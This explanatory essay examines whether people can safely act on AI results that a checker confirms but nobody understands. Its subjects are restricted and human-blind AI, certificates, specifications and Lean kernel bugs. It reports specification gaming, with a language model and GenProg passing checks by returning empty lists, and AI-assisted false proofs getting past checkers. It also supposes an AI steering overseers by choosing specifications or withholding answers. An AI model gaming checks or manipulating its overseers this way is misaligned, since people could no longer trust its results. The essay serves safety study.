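# Using AI results that people can check but not understand

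## Restricted AI and results that people can check but not understand

A restricted AI is one that its designers confine to a technical domain such as mathematics, software or engineering. It receives a precisely stated problem and returns a solution. Some AI safety researchers would go further and make the system human-blind, meaning that it has no model of human beings. Such a system would have no means of persuading people or working out what they meant by a careless request. Under the strictest proposals, people use a solution only if a simple program confirms that it meets an exact specification.

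A restricted AI may still produce output that no person can follow, such as a proof of several million lines or a circuit whose layout no engineer can explain. People would then know that the output meets the stated requirement but not why. Researchers disagree about whether it is safe to act on such results.

### The proposals and their motives

An early proposal restricted what an AI does with its answers. Holden Karnofsky (2012) distinguished tools from agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver may follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent would compute the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought that even a very capable AI would be far safer as a tool, since nothing in its instructions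 would give it a reason to mislead anyone. His definition also required a tool to summarise its calculation in a form that the user can follow, so it doesn't cover results that are too large or too strange to summarise.

A tool can still contain a great deal of knowledge about its users. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) asked for more research on systems that do not. Suppose an AI designs the transit network for a new city, and its developers first test it on invented city data. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments. If the system has learned what people approve of, its designs will be partly good and partly suited to winning approval, and human inspectors will struggle to tell the difference. If it has learned only about transit, the fact that a design looks good is better evidence that it is good. Kumar and Garrabrant call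 inspection in this second case an independent audit. They compare the first case to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that rising scores become a worse and worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

They also worried about bugs, because programmers make mistakes and a faulty system with a good psychological model of people could do worse things, such as manipulation, than a faulty system without one.

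Kumar and Garrabrant did not present these arguments as decisive, and they acknowledged the difficulties. A transit network is for people, so the task itself carries information about them, and even a puzzle carries a little about whoever designed it. Auditing leaks information too. Developers who reject each flawed design and then adjust the system are, over many rounds, selecting for designs whose flaws they miss, although this pressure is weaker than the one inside a system that models its judges. A human-blind system also cannot fill in what its users forgot to mention. Somebody has to turn a vague wish into an exact task, and Kumar and Garrabrant observe that exact statements of tasks usually leave out things people care about.

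STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, would restrict a model by training it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would inspect its internals to make sure that it considers nothing else. Arbital, a website of articles on AI alignment, describes a similar idea called a "behaviorist genie", an AI that understands matter and technology very well but represents minds only through a short list of approved models. A system restricted in either way would be little help with problems about people, including how to make later AI systems act as people intend. Either restriction would also rule out some kinds of supervision, because a system whose reasoning people closely oversee is likely to learn about its overseers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented under the Arbital article that the idea seemed so unlikely to become relevant that it did not deserve attention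 while more urgent work remained.

The most extreme version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, in which Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions and Bob keeps finding ways it could still do harm. Alice narrows the proposal until the system may only prove theorems that people have chosen in advance, from the standard axioms of set theory. A verifier reads the proof and outputs a single 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob concedes that this might work but thinks the system is now useless. When Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, Bob asks how that would save the world. He says that most of the work in his field lies in thinking up the theorems.

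Alice's machine produces the purest case of a result that people can check but not understand, because they never see the proof. Her example has become less far-fetched now that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic has proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The communities of Lean and its library Mathlib certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

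### Specifications, certificates and checkers

Computer scientists have long checked programs' answers without following how the programs reached them. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) sets out the general scheme. An ordinary program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y*, and the user has no way of knowing whether *y* is right. A certifying program also returns a certificate *w*, extra data that makes the answer easy to confirm. A second program, the checker, reads *x*, *y* and *w* and accepts or rejects the answer. The checker is usually much simpler than the program that found the answer, so people can examine it thoroughly or even prove it correct.

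One example is the problem of deciding whether the points in a network can each be coloured red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also outputs the colouring, and the checker goes through the lines one by one. If the answer is no, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours must alternate around a loop, which is impossible when the number of lines is odd. In a triangle, for example, the third point would need a colour different from both red and green. The checker only has to confirm that the lines exist in the network, form a closed loop, and are odd in number.

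McConnell and colleagues say that the program may be beyond the user's ability to understand. The user need not know how it found the loop, or why every network without a colouring must contain one. But they insist that the user understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring, and they consider this as important as the simplicity of the checker.

The specification is what the answer must satisfy. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines a program's specification as the types of its inputs and outputs and the conditions it must meet, all written in a formal language. In mathematics, the specification is the formal statement of the theorem, and the proof is the certificate. The checker is then a proof assistant such as Lean, whose trusted core, the kernel, checks every step. Lean users usually state theorems with the help of Mathlib, a library of definitions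 and theorems that experts have vetted.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose somebody asks a restricted AI for a program *f* that sorts lists of numbers, and writes this specification:

$$\text{for every list } x:\quad f(x) \text{ is in order.}$$

"In order" needs a definition too. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on proving a sorting program correct, defines it with three rules. The empty list is in order. A list with one item is in order. A longer list is in order if its first item is no greater than its second and everything after the first item is in order.

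The AI returns a program that always outputs the empty list, along with a proof that consists of citing the first rule. The checker correctly accepts, because the proof is valid and the program meets its specification on every input.

Anyone who reads the three lines of this program can see what is wrong, but nobody would spot the same flaw by reading a million lines of dense code. A single test run would still expose it. A subtler program could sort properly but drop one item from any list longer than a billion. Its output would always be in order, it would have an equally valid proof, and ordinary tests would not catch the error.

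The repair is one more condition:

$$\text{for every list } x:\quad f(x) \text{ is in order, and } f(x) \text{ is a permutation of } x.$$

A permutation of *x* contains exactly the items of *x*, each as many times as before, in any order. Given the input [3, 1, 2], the first program returns the empty list, which contains none of the three items, so the statement about it is false. A false statement has no valid proof, so the checker will reject whatever the AI submits. The program that drops an item from huge lists fails in the same way, however long its code is. The checker can reject these proofs without anyone reading either program, but someone did have to notice that a condition was missing, and in the three-line case they noticed by reading the program.

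The new condition must do more than require that every item in the output also occur in the input, because the empty list has no items and would satisfy that requirement. Bursuc and colleagues report a similar case, in which a language model had to write a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its program returned the empty list, which met the specification's condition about membership, and the proof checker accepted the program. The problem is older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a trial at MIT Lincoln Labs of GenProg, software that repairs programs by a process modelled on evolution. The researchers' tests checked only whether a faulty sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg "repaired" the program by making it always return an empty list.

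Language models cannot yet write formal specifications reliably either. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests how well they turn a problem description into a formal specification. One problem needed pairs of numbers with no common factor other than 1, but GPT-5.3-Codex only ruled out pairs in which both numbers are even, so its specification accepted 3 and 6. On a different problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification so convoluted that it rejected correct solutions. People can notice when a specification is too strict because correct solutions fail, but they get no such warning when it is too weak.

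Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a result meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that meeting the specification serves the need behind it. The empty-list program did meet its specification, but it was worthless for the need behind it. A problem is misposed when its specification does not express what the people who wrote it wanted. Even the repaired sorting problem could be misposed for some purposes, because it sets no limit on running time. A program that took a century to sort a thousand names would satisfy it.

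### The statement, the result and the AI

People who argue about "understanding" an AI's output may mean different things. One is understanding the statement that the checker confirmed. For example, mathematicians asked whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three of them with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all share a colour. A schoolchild can understand that question. The answer is no. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, put the certificate for that answer at roughly 200 terabytes, which a computing cluster needs about two days to check.

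Understanding a result is different from checking it. From here on, "comprehension" means a person's understanding of why a result holds or works, good enough to explain, adapt and reuse it. Nobody has that for 200 terabytes of case-checking, but length alone does not rule it out. Yu and Jia also describe Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. The machine-checked version expands to hundreds of millions of elementary steps, but specialists can study the informal argument, which fits into a few hundred printed pages.

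People may also not understand the AI itself, including what goes on inside it and why it produced a particular output. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that people do not need this knowledge when they can check the outputs independently, and that having it would not be enough to justify using a system. The paper is about AI in fields such as health care and credit, where checks are mostly statistical or institutional. Its first claim is stronger for a restricted AI with a formal checker, because the validity of a certificate does not depend on what produced it. The paper adds that a formal check is decisive only within the formal system used to state the problem, a limit that matters just as much here.

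The dispute is about whether people can safely use a result that nobody understands, if they understand the specification and their checker has accepted the result. Both sides can agree that somebody must understand the statement, and both can leave the AI a black box. Those who think checking is enough would put the human effort into the specification, as with the second condition on the sorting program. The research programme called guaranteed safe AI extends this approach to machines that act in the physical world. It adds a world model, which is a formal description of the environment, and safety claims are proved relative to that model.

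Critics answer that they cannot, and make four claims. People who don't understand a result will fail to notice that the problem was misposed, as with the empty list in a million lines of code. They will miss side effects that the specification doesn't cover. They will judge poorly whether the result is relevant to what they need, which is similar to Bob's complaint about the Riemann hypothesis. And they will be unable to reuse the insight behind the result on the next problem. Yu and Jia point out that mathematicians have traditionally wanted transferable concepts from a proof as well as correctness.

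## The argument that a passed check is enough

People who think that checking is enough accept that a checked result can still turn out badly. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. A sound checker, meaning one that never accepts an invalid certificate, has accepted the result.
2. The specification expresses what the users need.
3. The world model behind the specification holds wherever people use the result.
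4. The result does no harm outside what the specification and the world model cover.

Therefore the result is safe to use.

Suppose a water company asks a restricted AI for a program to control the gates of a dam. The company's world model treats the lake as a tank with straight sides and surface area *A*, so the water level *h* changes according to

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{\text{inflow} - \text{outflow}}{A}.$$

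The model also has a maximum inflow of 300 cubic metres a second and open gates that can release 500. The specification requires the level to stay at or below 40 metres for every inflow the model allows. The AI returns 50,000 lines of code and a proof, and the checker accepts the proof.

Several things could still go wrong. The program might open the gates and leave them open, which would drain the lake and leave a town without water. In that case, the specification omitted something the company needed. A storm might bring 600 cubic metres of water a second when the proof assumed at most 300, so the proof would no longer apply. Or the program might open the gates fully within seconds whenever the lake nears 40 metres, and the wave could drown people fishing downstream, who are not included in the model or the specification.

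If all four premises are true, there is little left to dispute. The main question is whether people can always establish them without understanding the result, by using tests, simulations and their knowledge of the task. An engineer who knows dams, for example, can ask about droughts, storms and anglers without opening the program. Critics have to show that people can sometimes establish a premise only by understanding the result, not just that reading the program would have helped. Reading exposed the sorting program that returned an empty list, but a single test or a textbook definition of sorting would have exposed it too.

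### Who makes the argument

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest version of this argument in *Provably safe systems*. They plan for the possibility of hostile artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. "Even the most powerful AGI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem," they write. AI would discover the algorithms, write the code and prove that the code meets its specification. People would write the specification, with AI helping them make sure that nothing desirable is missing. AI would never write the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a proof language whose checker takes about 300 lines of Python, short enough for a person to read.

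Under one proposal, powerful hardware would run only programs that come with a proof. This extends proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. A DNA synthesis machine would likewise run only with a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is necessary. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that a proof is enough. The theorem only covers what follows from a formal description, so it doesn't establish whether the description fits the world.

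In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) addressed the worry that the AI's program and proof would be too long for anyone to understand. He answered that a needle is hard to find in a haystack but easy to recognise once found. In a small demonstration, he and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, and their software then extracted the method the network had learned and rewrote it as Python code. They translated the code into Dafny, a language for verified programs, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. The task was easier because the definition of addition is undisputed.

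Tegmark calls this way of making software "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding, where people describe what they want in plain English and get code that may have bugs. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) described a process in which a human writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and the proof, and a small checker decides whether the proof is valid. He said his group was applying this approach to the messaging app Signal.

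In 2025, Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues measured how often vericoding worked by giving off-the-shelf language models 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of those in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verification tool for the programming language Rust) and 27 percent in Lean. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a failed attempt does no harm because the checker rejects it. But even a perfect score would not show whether the specifications were any good. The survey of benchmarks in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) indicates that this benchmark tests the writing of code and proofs, while another, VERINA, also tests the writing of specifications.

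In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to systems that act in the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the seventeen authors. If the checker can establish that the AI or its output meets the specification relative to the world model, they write, the guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". They rank verification methods from 0 to 10 and reserve the top level for proofs concise enough for people to read. In a footnote, they add that the level below is enough for formal proofs, because people "need not understand the system or proof", only the checker's short code. They do want people to understand the assumptions in the world model, which "ideally should be interpretable and understandable" because people have to trust that it is correct.

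They also show how an uncertain world model weakens a flawless proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a system with a proof of safety relative to that model will be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Say the dam's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.9999 to the power 8,760 is about 0.42, so the proof guarantees only a 42 percent chance of safety for the year. The real chance may be much higher, since not every departure from the model causes a flood, but the proof can't establish that. To raise the guarantee above 99 percent, the hourly chance of failure would have to be about one in a million.

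### Compilers and medicines

Everyday life seems to support the argument. Few programmers ever read the processor instructions that a compiler produces from their code. Most patients couldn't explain how their medicines work. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy government experts before it can sell a drug. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark proposed banning AGI without quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans selling drugs without figures for their side effects.

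The compiler is a weaker precedent than it looks. Its developers understand it, so when it mistranslates a program, someone can find the fault and fix it. The programmer relies on their understanding, which is missing when nobody understands a result. The compiler also has much less freedom than a restricted AI. Its user has already written the whole program, and the translation must behave the same way. By contrast, the water company wrote one condition and let the AI choose any program that satisfied it.

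Some tasks for a restricted AI do resemble compiling. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is translating a program from C into Rust, with a proof that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. The case for relying on a passed check is about as strong here as it can be, because the old program serves as most of the specification and people know from using it whether it does what they need.

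Medicines come closer to the disputed case, because sometimes not even their makers understood them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. But a clinical trial tests a drug on real patients, so a doctor can notice a rash that nobody thought to ask about. A proof about a formal model can't reveal a side effect that the model leaves out. Regulators can also start with a few patients and withdraw a drug that does harm. Medicine is therefore a precedent for acting on a result without understanding it when people can try it on a small scale and stop, but not for acting on a certificate alone.

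Bridges are an awkward case for both sides. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. They offer this as an argument for quantitative guarantees, but on their own account, understanding made bridges safer. Defenders of checking can reply that engineers needed a general theory of loads and materials, which they can use to determine what any bridge must withstand, even one whose design they couldn't have thought of. That reply seems right but incomplete. Engineers build such theories partly by working out why particular bridges stand or fall, and they would learn less from designs that nobody can explain.

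### Yudkowsky's denial

In *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky denies that a checkable output could ever be powerful enough to matter. He thinks safety requires a "pivotal act", one very large step that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this and uses it only as a rough measure of the power required.

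People can't carry out such an act today. An AI that could plan one would therefore have to know things about the world that people don't, so people couldn't work out everything the plan would do. If they could, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field and useless for this purpose. Yudkowsky concludes, in item 30 of his list, that there is no pivotal output that people can check and then safely use. He thinks safe AI is possible in principle, and says people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

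This argument barely weakens the premise about the checker, since a proof checker doesn't depend on what its users know about the world. It applies to the world model and to effects outside that model, because if a plan exploits facts that nobody knows, the model won't include them.

An AI that must prove its claims relative to a model that people wrote can't rely on facts people don't know, because its proof would fail. It can still find consequences of the model that people would never have found. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't distinguish unknown facts from unknown consequences of known facts. A restricted AI in mathematics, or in engineering with well-understood materials, works mostly with such consequences. His objection is much stronger for a plan to change world politics than for a circuit.

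He has made a similar concession. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes him telling Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would switch to that line of research at once. He imagined aliens who promise an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. He thought a fairly shallow system that had learned a vast number of proof patterns might find such a proof without the general reasoning he fears. But nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would make the world safe.

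Yudkowsky's dialogue about the proof oracle reaches the same conclusion. After Bob calls the machine useless, Alice replies that it could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob answers that his own field would be perhaps a week or a month ahead, because people in it rarely know which theorem they want. So Alice offers to let the machine suggest theorems, for instance by outlining a design for an AI and proving something about it. Bob worries that the design could contain a deadly trick that the theorem doesn't cover, and that the machine would gain a lot of influence over how people build AI by choosing what to propose. The proof would be valid, but the AI would have picked the specification, so the argument for relying on a passed check covers only problems that people pose for themselves.

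### Replies to the denial

Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the claim about checkability is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggests in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that this belief explains most of the difference between Christiano's views and his own. He guesses that Christiano thinks verification is easy in some stronger sense than just being easier than generation.

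The stronger sense matters here, because a result may be far easier to check than to find and still be too hard for people to check. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. A formal checker would have rejected it straight away. Christiano's claim is very secure for formal proofs but much less secure for plans that people have to judge by reading.

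He also rejects the idea of a pivotal act. In his view, AI systems could lower the risk by contributing to alignment research or by demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and no single contribution would have to be decisive. If so, a checked result can be worth having even if it doesn't remove the risk by itself.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects the views of eight researchers at Google's AI laboratory. Item 30 of those arguments was among the points that divided them most. One objected that verification is easier than generation, and another objected to the pivotal-act framing. A related claim was better received: people can't judge an output's consequences because these depend on how it affects a world they only partly understand. One researcher strongly agreed. Another mostly agreed but thought that people might evaluate the AI's reasoning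 instead. That may be good advice, but it gives up the argument that checking alone is enough, since following the reasoning is a way of understanding the result.

A more technical reply, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, tries to make the proof oracle useful. Engineers can learn from one bit that a suitable design exists, but they need the design itself. Many designs may satisfy the specification, and an AI with its own aims could pick one that suits those aims. The paper proposes asking for the shortest acceptable answer and, if several are equally short, the first in dictionary order. Only one answer is then correct, so the AI can either supply it or fail.

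Users would get that answer by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether an acceptable design shorter than a thousand bits exists, and whether one of the shortest begins with a 1. The AI can back up a "yes" by producing the design, but it has nothing to produce for a "no". The proposal therefore uses interactive proofs, in which the checker asks a series of questions that depend on random choices hidden from the AI. An AI that defends a false claim will almost certainly fail at least one of these questions.

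This takes away the AI's freedom to choose but doesn't fix a bad specification. The shortest program that meets the first version of the sorting specification is very likely one that always returns the empty list. According to the proposal itself, nobody has a mathematical definition of the questions that matter most for AI safety. The proposal also describes a possibly fatal loophole, in which an AI could withhold answers it is able to give so that people turn to other questions and end up with a plan that suits the AI.

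### What changes if the AI is human-blind

A proof checker can't be manipulated the way a person can, so human-blindness, meaning that the system has no model of people, adds little support to the first premise when the check is entirely formal. It helps more when people do part of the checking, for instance by judging whether a simulation is realistic. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and a human-blind system couldn't plan any of these. Such a system would still understand software, so it could find a bug in the checker.

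Keeping the AI from knowing about people may be difficult. When Alice promises not to tell her AI about people, Bob replies that it may deduce a great deal from its own code. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no one can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skills. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover, can only add to a library of formal facts, and learns only from mathematics and computer science. But much of its training text would still be ordinary prose that people wrote for other people.

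A human-blind system's biggest problem is with the specification. *Thoughts on Human Models* notes that human values are hard to specify, so much safety research has AI learn them from what people say and do. A human-blind system can't do that. It also can't infer that a company asking for a dam that never overflows still wants it to hold water. Bursuc and colleagues found that adding plain-language descriptions to the formal specifications made no significant difference to the models' success rate. So a system that can't interpret such descriptions might pass the check about as often as one that can. The problem would appear later, when people use a program that meets a faulty specification.

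A human-blind system can still help its users find such faults. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ, which requires no knowledge of people. Given both versions of the sorting specification and the input [3, 1, 2], the system could return the empty list, which one version accepts and the other rejects. Anyone can then see which version is right, although somebody has to think of the second version first.

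The world model raises a harder problem. The system that designs the dam's program will protect the anglers only if the model includes something on the riverbank and the specification forbids the wave from reaching it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and interpretable. They suggest instead that the model include a broad set of possible behaviours and that the proof hold for all of them. The company could assume that someone may be standing anywhere on the bank at any moment, and require that the river never rise by more than ten centimetres in ten minutes. This protects the anglers while giving the AI almost no information about human psychology.

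It works less well for harm that depends on how people respond. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that once drivers are used to self-driving cars, they may become more aggressive around them, which would make earlier safety records less reliable. Similarly, people in a town that hasn't flooded for twenty years may start building houses beside the river. To include such responses in the world model, the company would have to describe how people form expectations and act on them, which would give the system more information about people. If the company leaves them out, the system can't take them into account.

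An AI limited to pure mathematics doesn't need a world model, but its results can still cause harm. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using a theorem-proving AI to attack the most widely used forms of cryptography and to find unknown security flaws in software. Even with a clear specification and a valid certificate, giving the users exactly what they asked for would harm the people whose messages became readable. A human-blind system would have no information that those people exist.

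## What a passed check establishes

The first premise of the argument for relying on a check is that a sound checker has accepted the result. The computer scientist Marijn Heule came to this subject through a mistake that testing had missed. In *Brute trust* (2018), he recalls that his colleague Armin Biere had tested a new technique in one of the world's best SAT solvers on a million small problems and found no errors. Heule studied the code for a few weeks, then constructed by hand a problem that had a solution but that the program reported as having none. The idea behind the technique was wrong, so more tests of the same kind might never have exposed the mistake.

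A SAT solver reads a list of clauses, each containing one or more alternatives. It looks for an assignment of true or false to the variables that makes at least one alternative in every clause true. If the solver finds one, it prints it, and anyone can confirm that it works. If the solver reports that no solution exists, it has no assignment to print. Since 2013, the organisers of the international SAT competitions have therefore counted a report of no solution as correct only if a certificate for it passes a check.

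### A proof in two steps

Here is a problem with two variables and four clauses:

1. *a* or *b*
2. *a* or not *b*
3. not *a* or *b*
4. not *a* or not *b*

It has no solution, and a certificate can show this in two steps. The first step is the clause "*a*". To test it, the checker assumes *a* is false. Clause 1 then forces *b* to be true, which violates clause 2. So *a* must be true in any solution, and the checker adds "*a*" to the list as clause 5.

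The second step derives the contradiction. Clause 5 makes *a* true, and clause 3 then makes *b* true, which makes clause 4 false. This time the checker assumed nothing, so the clauses themselves must conflict.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, uses the same example to explain LRAT, a common format for certificates. With 1 for *a* and 2 for *b*, the whole certificate is:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
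6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line starts with the number of the new clause, followed by its contents and a zero. The line then lists the earlier clauses that the checker should use, in order, and ends with another zero. Clause 6 is empty. An empty clause has no alternatives, so it can't be true, and a certificate that reaches one shows that the problem has no solution.

An older format, DRAT, leaves out the list of earlier clauses, so the checker has to search for them. An LRAT checker doesn't search, which makes it simple enough for people to prove correct. Both formats also allow a step that discards some solutions, as long as at least one remains if there were any to begin with. In a colouring problem, for instance, the colours are interchangeable, so a solver may assume that the number 1 is red.

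Anyone can check one of these lines with a pencil, but a real certificate may contain millions of them, or far more. A reader who has followed the two steps above understands why a valid certificate rules out a solution, as McConnell and colleagues required of users. The reader still does not know why a particular problem with thousands of variables has no solution.

### Certificates of hundreds of terabytes

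The problem of colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*² translates almost directly into clauses. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, gave each number a variable that is true if the number is red. Each triple that satisfies the equation, such as 3, 4 and 5, gets one clause requiring at least one of its numbers to be red and another requiring at least one to be blue.

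The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured in this way, and a computer can check a colouring in a second. Heule and colleagues proved that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot be coloured this way by splitting the problem into a million cases. Solving them took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 cores. The DRAT certificate filled almost 200 terabytes and took another 16,000 hours to check.

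They did find a short reason why the colouring breaks down at 7,825. In every valid colouring of the smaller numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. Since

$$5180^2 + 5865^2 = 7825^2 = 625^2 + 7800^2,$$

neither colour is available for 7,825. But nobody has a short reason why those four numbers must have those colours.

Their checking program, drat-trim, had not been proved correct. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp regenerated the certificate, added details that make checking simpler, and ran a checker that they had proved correct in the proof assistant Coq. The certificate grew to 389 terabytes, and the check took 2,608 days of processor time. The result still depended on whether the clauses expressed the original question, but the program that wrote the clauses has only 19 lines,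 so people can read it.

Heule then solved a harder problem, about Schur numbers. The Schur number for a given number of colours is the largest *n* for which the whole numbers from 1 to *n* can be coloured so that *a*, *b* and *c* never all share a colour when *a* + *b* = *c*, even if *a* and *b* are equal. A short argument shows that the Schur number for two colours is 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) proves that the Schur number for five colours is 160.

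The solution took 14 years of processor time, during which the solver added 11 trillion clauses. The compressed LRAT certificate filled 2.18 petabytes. Producing it from the solver's output took 20.5 years of processor time, and checking it took another 15.6, using a checker that Heule and others had proved correct in ACL2, another proof assistant. To guard against the checker misreading its input, Heule had it print the formula it had read, and a standard file-comparison program confirmed that this matched the original. Only the translation of the puzzle into clauses, about a dozen lines of code, lacked a machine-checked proof.

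Files this large are hard to keep. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, found that the link to a 68-gigabyte archive for regenerating the Pythagorean certificate no longer worked in August 2026. His tool checks a certificate while the solver is still producing it, so nobody has to store it. He used it to check 174 terabytes of certificates for a theorem in geometry. For five other problems, he also proved in Lean that the clauses express the mathematical question, so people who use those results don't have to trust a translation program.

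### Alien truths

In *The Science of Brute Force*, Heule and Kullmann (2017) defend results like these against the complaint that they teach nobody anything. They call a statement "alien" if it is short and provable but has only very long proofs. The four-colour theorem doesn't qualify, because people devised its hundreds of cases and left only the checking to a machine. In the Pythagorean problem, a solver found most of the cases itself. Searching all 2 to the power 7,825 colourings one by one would have been hopeless.

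Heule and Kullmann argue that some truths may have no short proof, so mathematicians who refuse long proofs will leave random gaps in their knowledge. They also say that questions of safety and security need answers now, and that knowing the answer matters more there than understanding it, provided people can trust it. SAT solvers already search hardware designs for faults. Proving that a chip has no fault of the specified kind is like proving that no valid colouring exists.

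A certificate's length needn't reduce confidence in it, because a checker applies the same simple rules to every line. With a chip, though, the engineer must still have specified the right kinds of fault to check for. A proof that looks incomprehensible may also have a readable replacement. For example, solvers settled one case of the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns sequences of +1 and −1, and a mathematician later found a general proof.

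### False proofs that passed

A SAT checker applies a handful of rules. Checking proofs in Lean is harder, because mathematicians use Lean to define new kinds of objects, and Lean's kernel has to check that each definition makes sense. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. According to the conjecture, if you take a number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and keep repeating this, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, although it was worthless.

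skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, gives long excerpts from an explanation by Leo de Moura, Lean's creator. For certain complicated definitions, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary one. If the original had parameters that it never used, they disappeared from the auxiliary definition, and the kernel forgot to check them. Somebody could put a meaningless expression there and use it to derive a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the kernel would have accepted a proof of anything. Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem on 28 July by cutting the false proof down to a small one, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after his report.

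The usual defence against such bugs is a second kernel, written separately. The main one for Lean, nanoda, did check the forgotten parameters, but a week-old version accepted the disproof anyway. An unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had only just fixed, let the meaningless expression through. Lean4lean, another checker, shared the original bug because its author had adapted that part from Lean's own kernel.

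If two kernels each missed one false proof in a thousand, at random, a false proof would get past both about once in a million attempts. That calculation fails when a person or an AI can search for a proof that exploits bugs in both. De Moura concluded that independent kernels still help, since this proof needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. He also said that this "is going to keep happening," according to a security notice (Openwall, 2026).

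There have been other cases. Lean's release notes (2026) describe another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and the developers fixed on 22 July. The notes for Lean's September release (2026) report fixes for three kernel bugs found by using AI to attack the kernel, one of which may be Hulin's. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof of that theorem as correct. The bug responsible was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a piece of text.

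SAT checkers have also had bugs. Philipp found that drat-trim treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads 010 as 8. Given a problem that required variable 8 to be true and variable 10, written "010", to be false, it applied both conditions to variable 8 and reported a contradiction. Another program accepted a final step that had no justification. The checkers that Philipp's project had proved correct rejected all these bad certificates.

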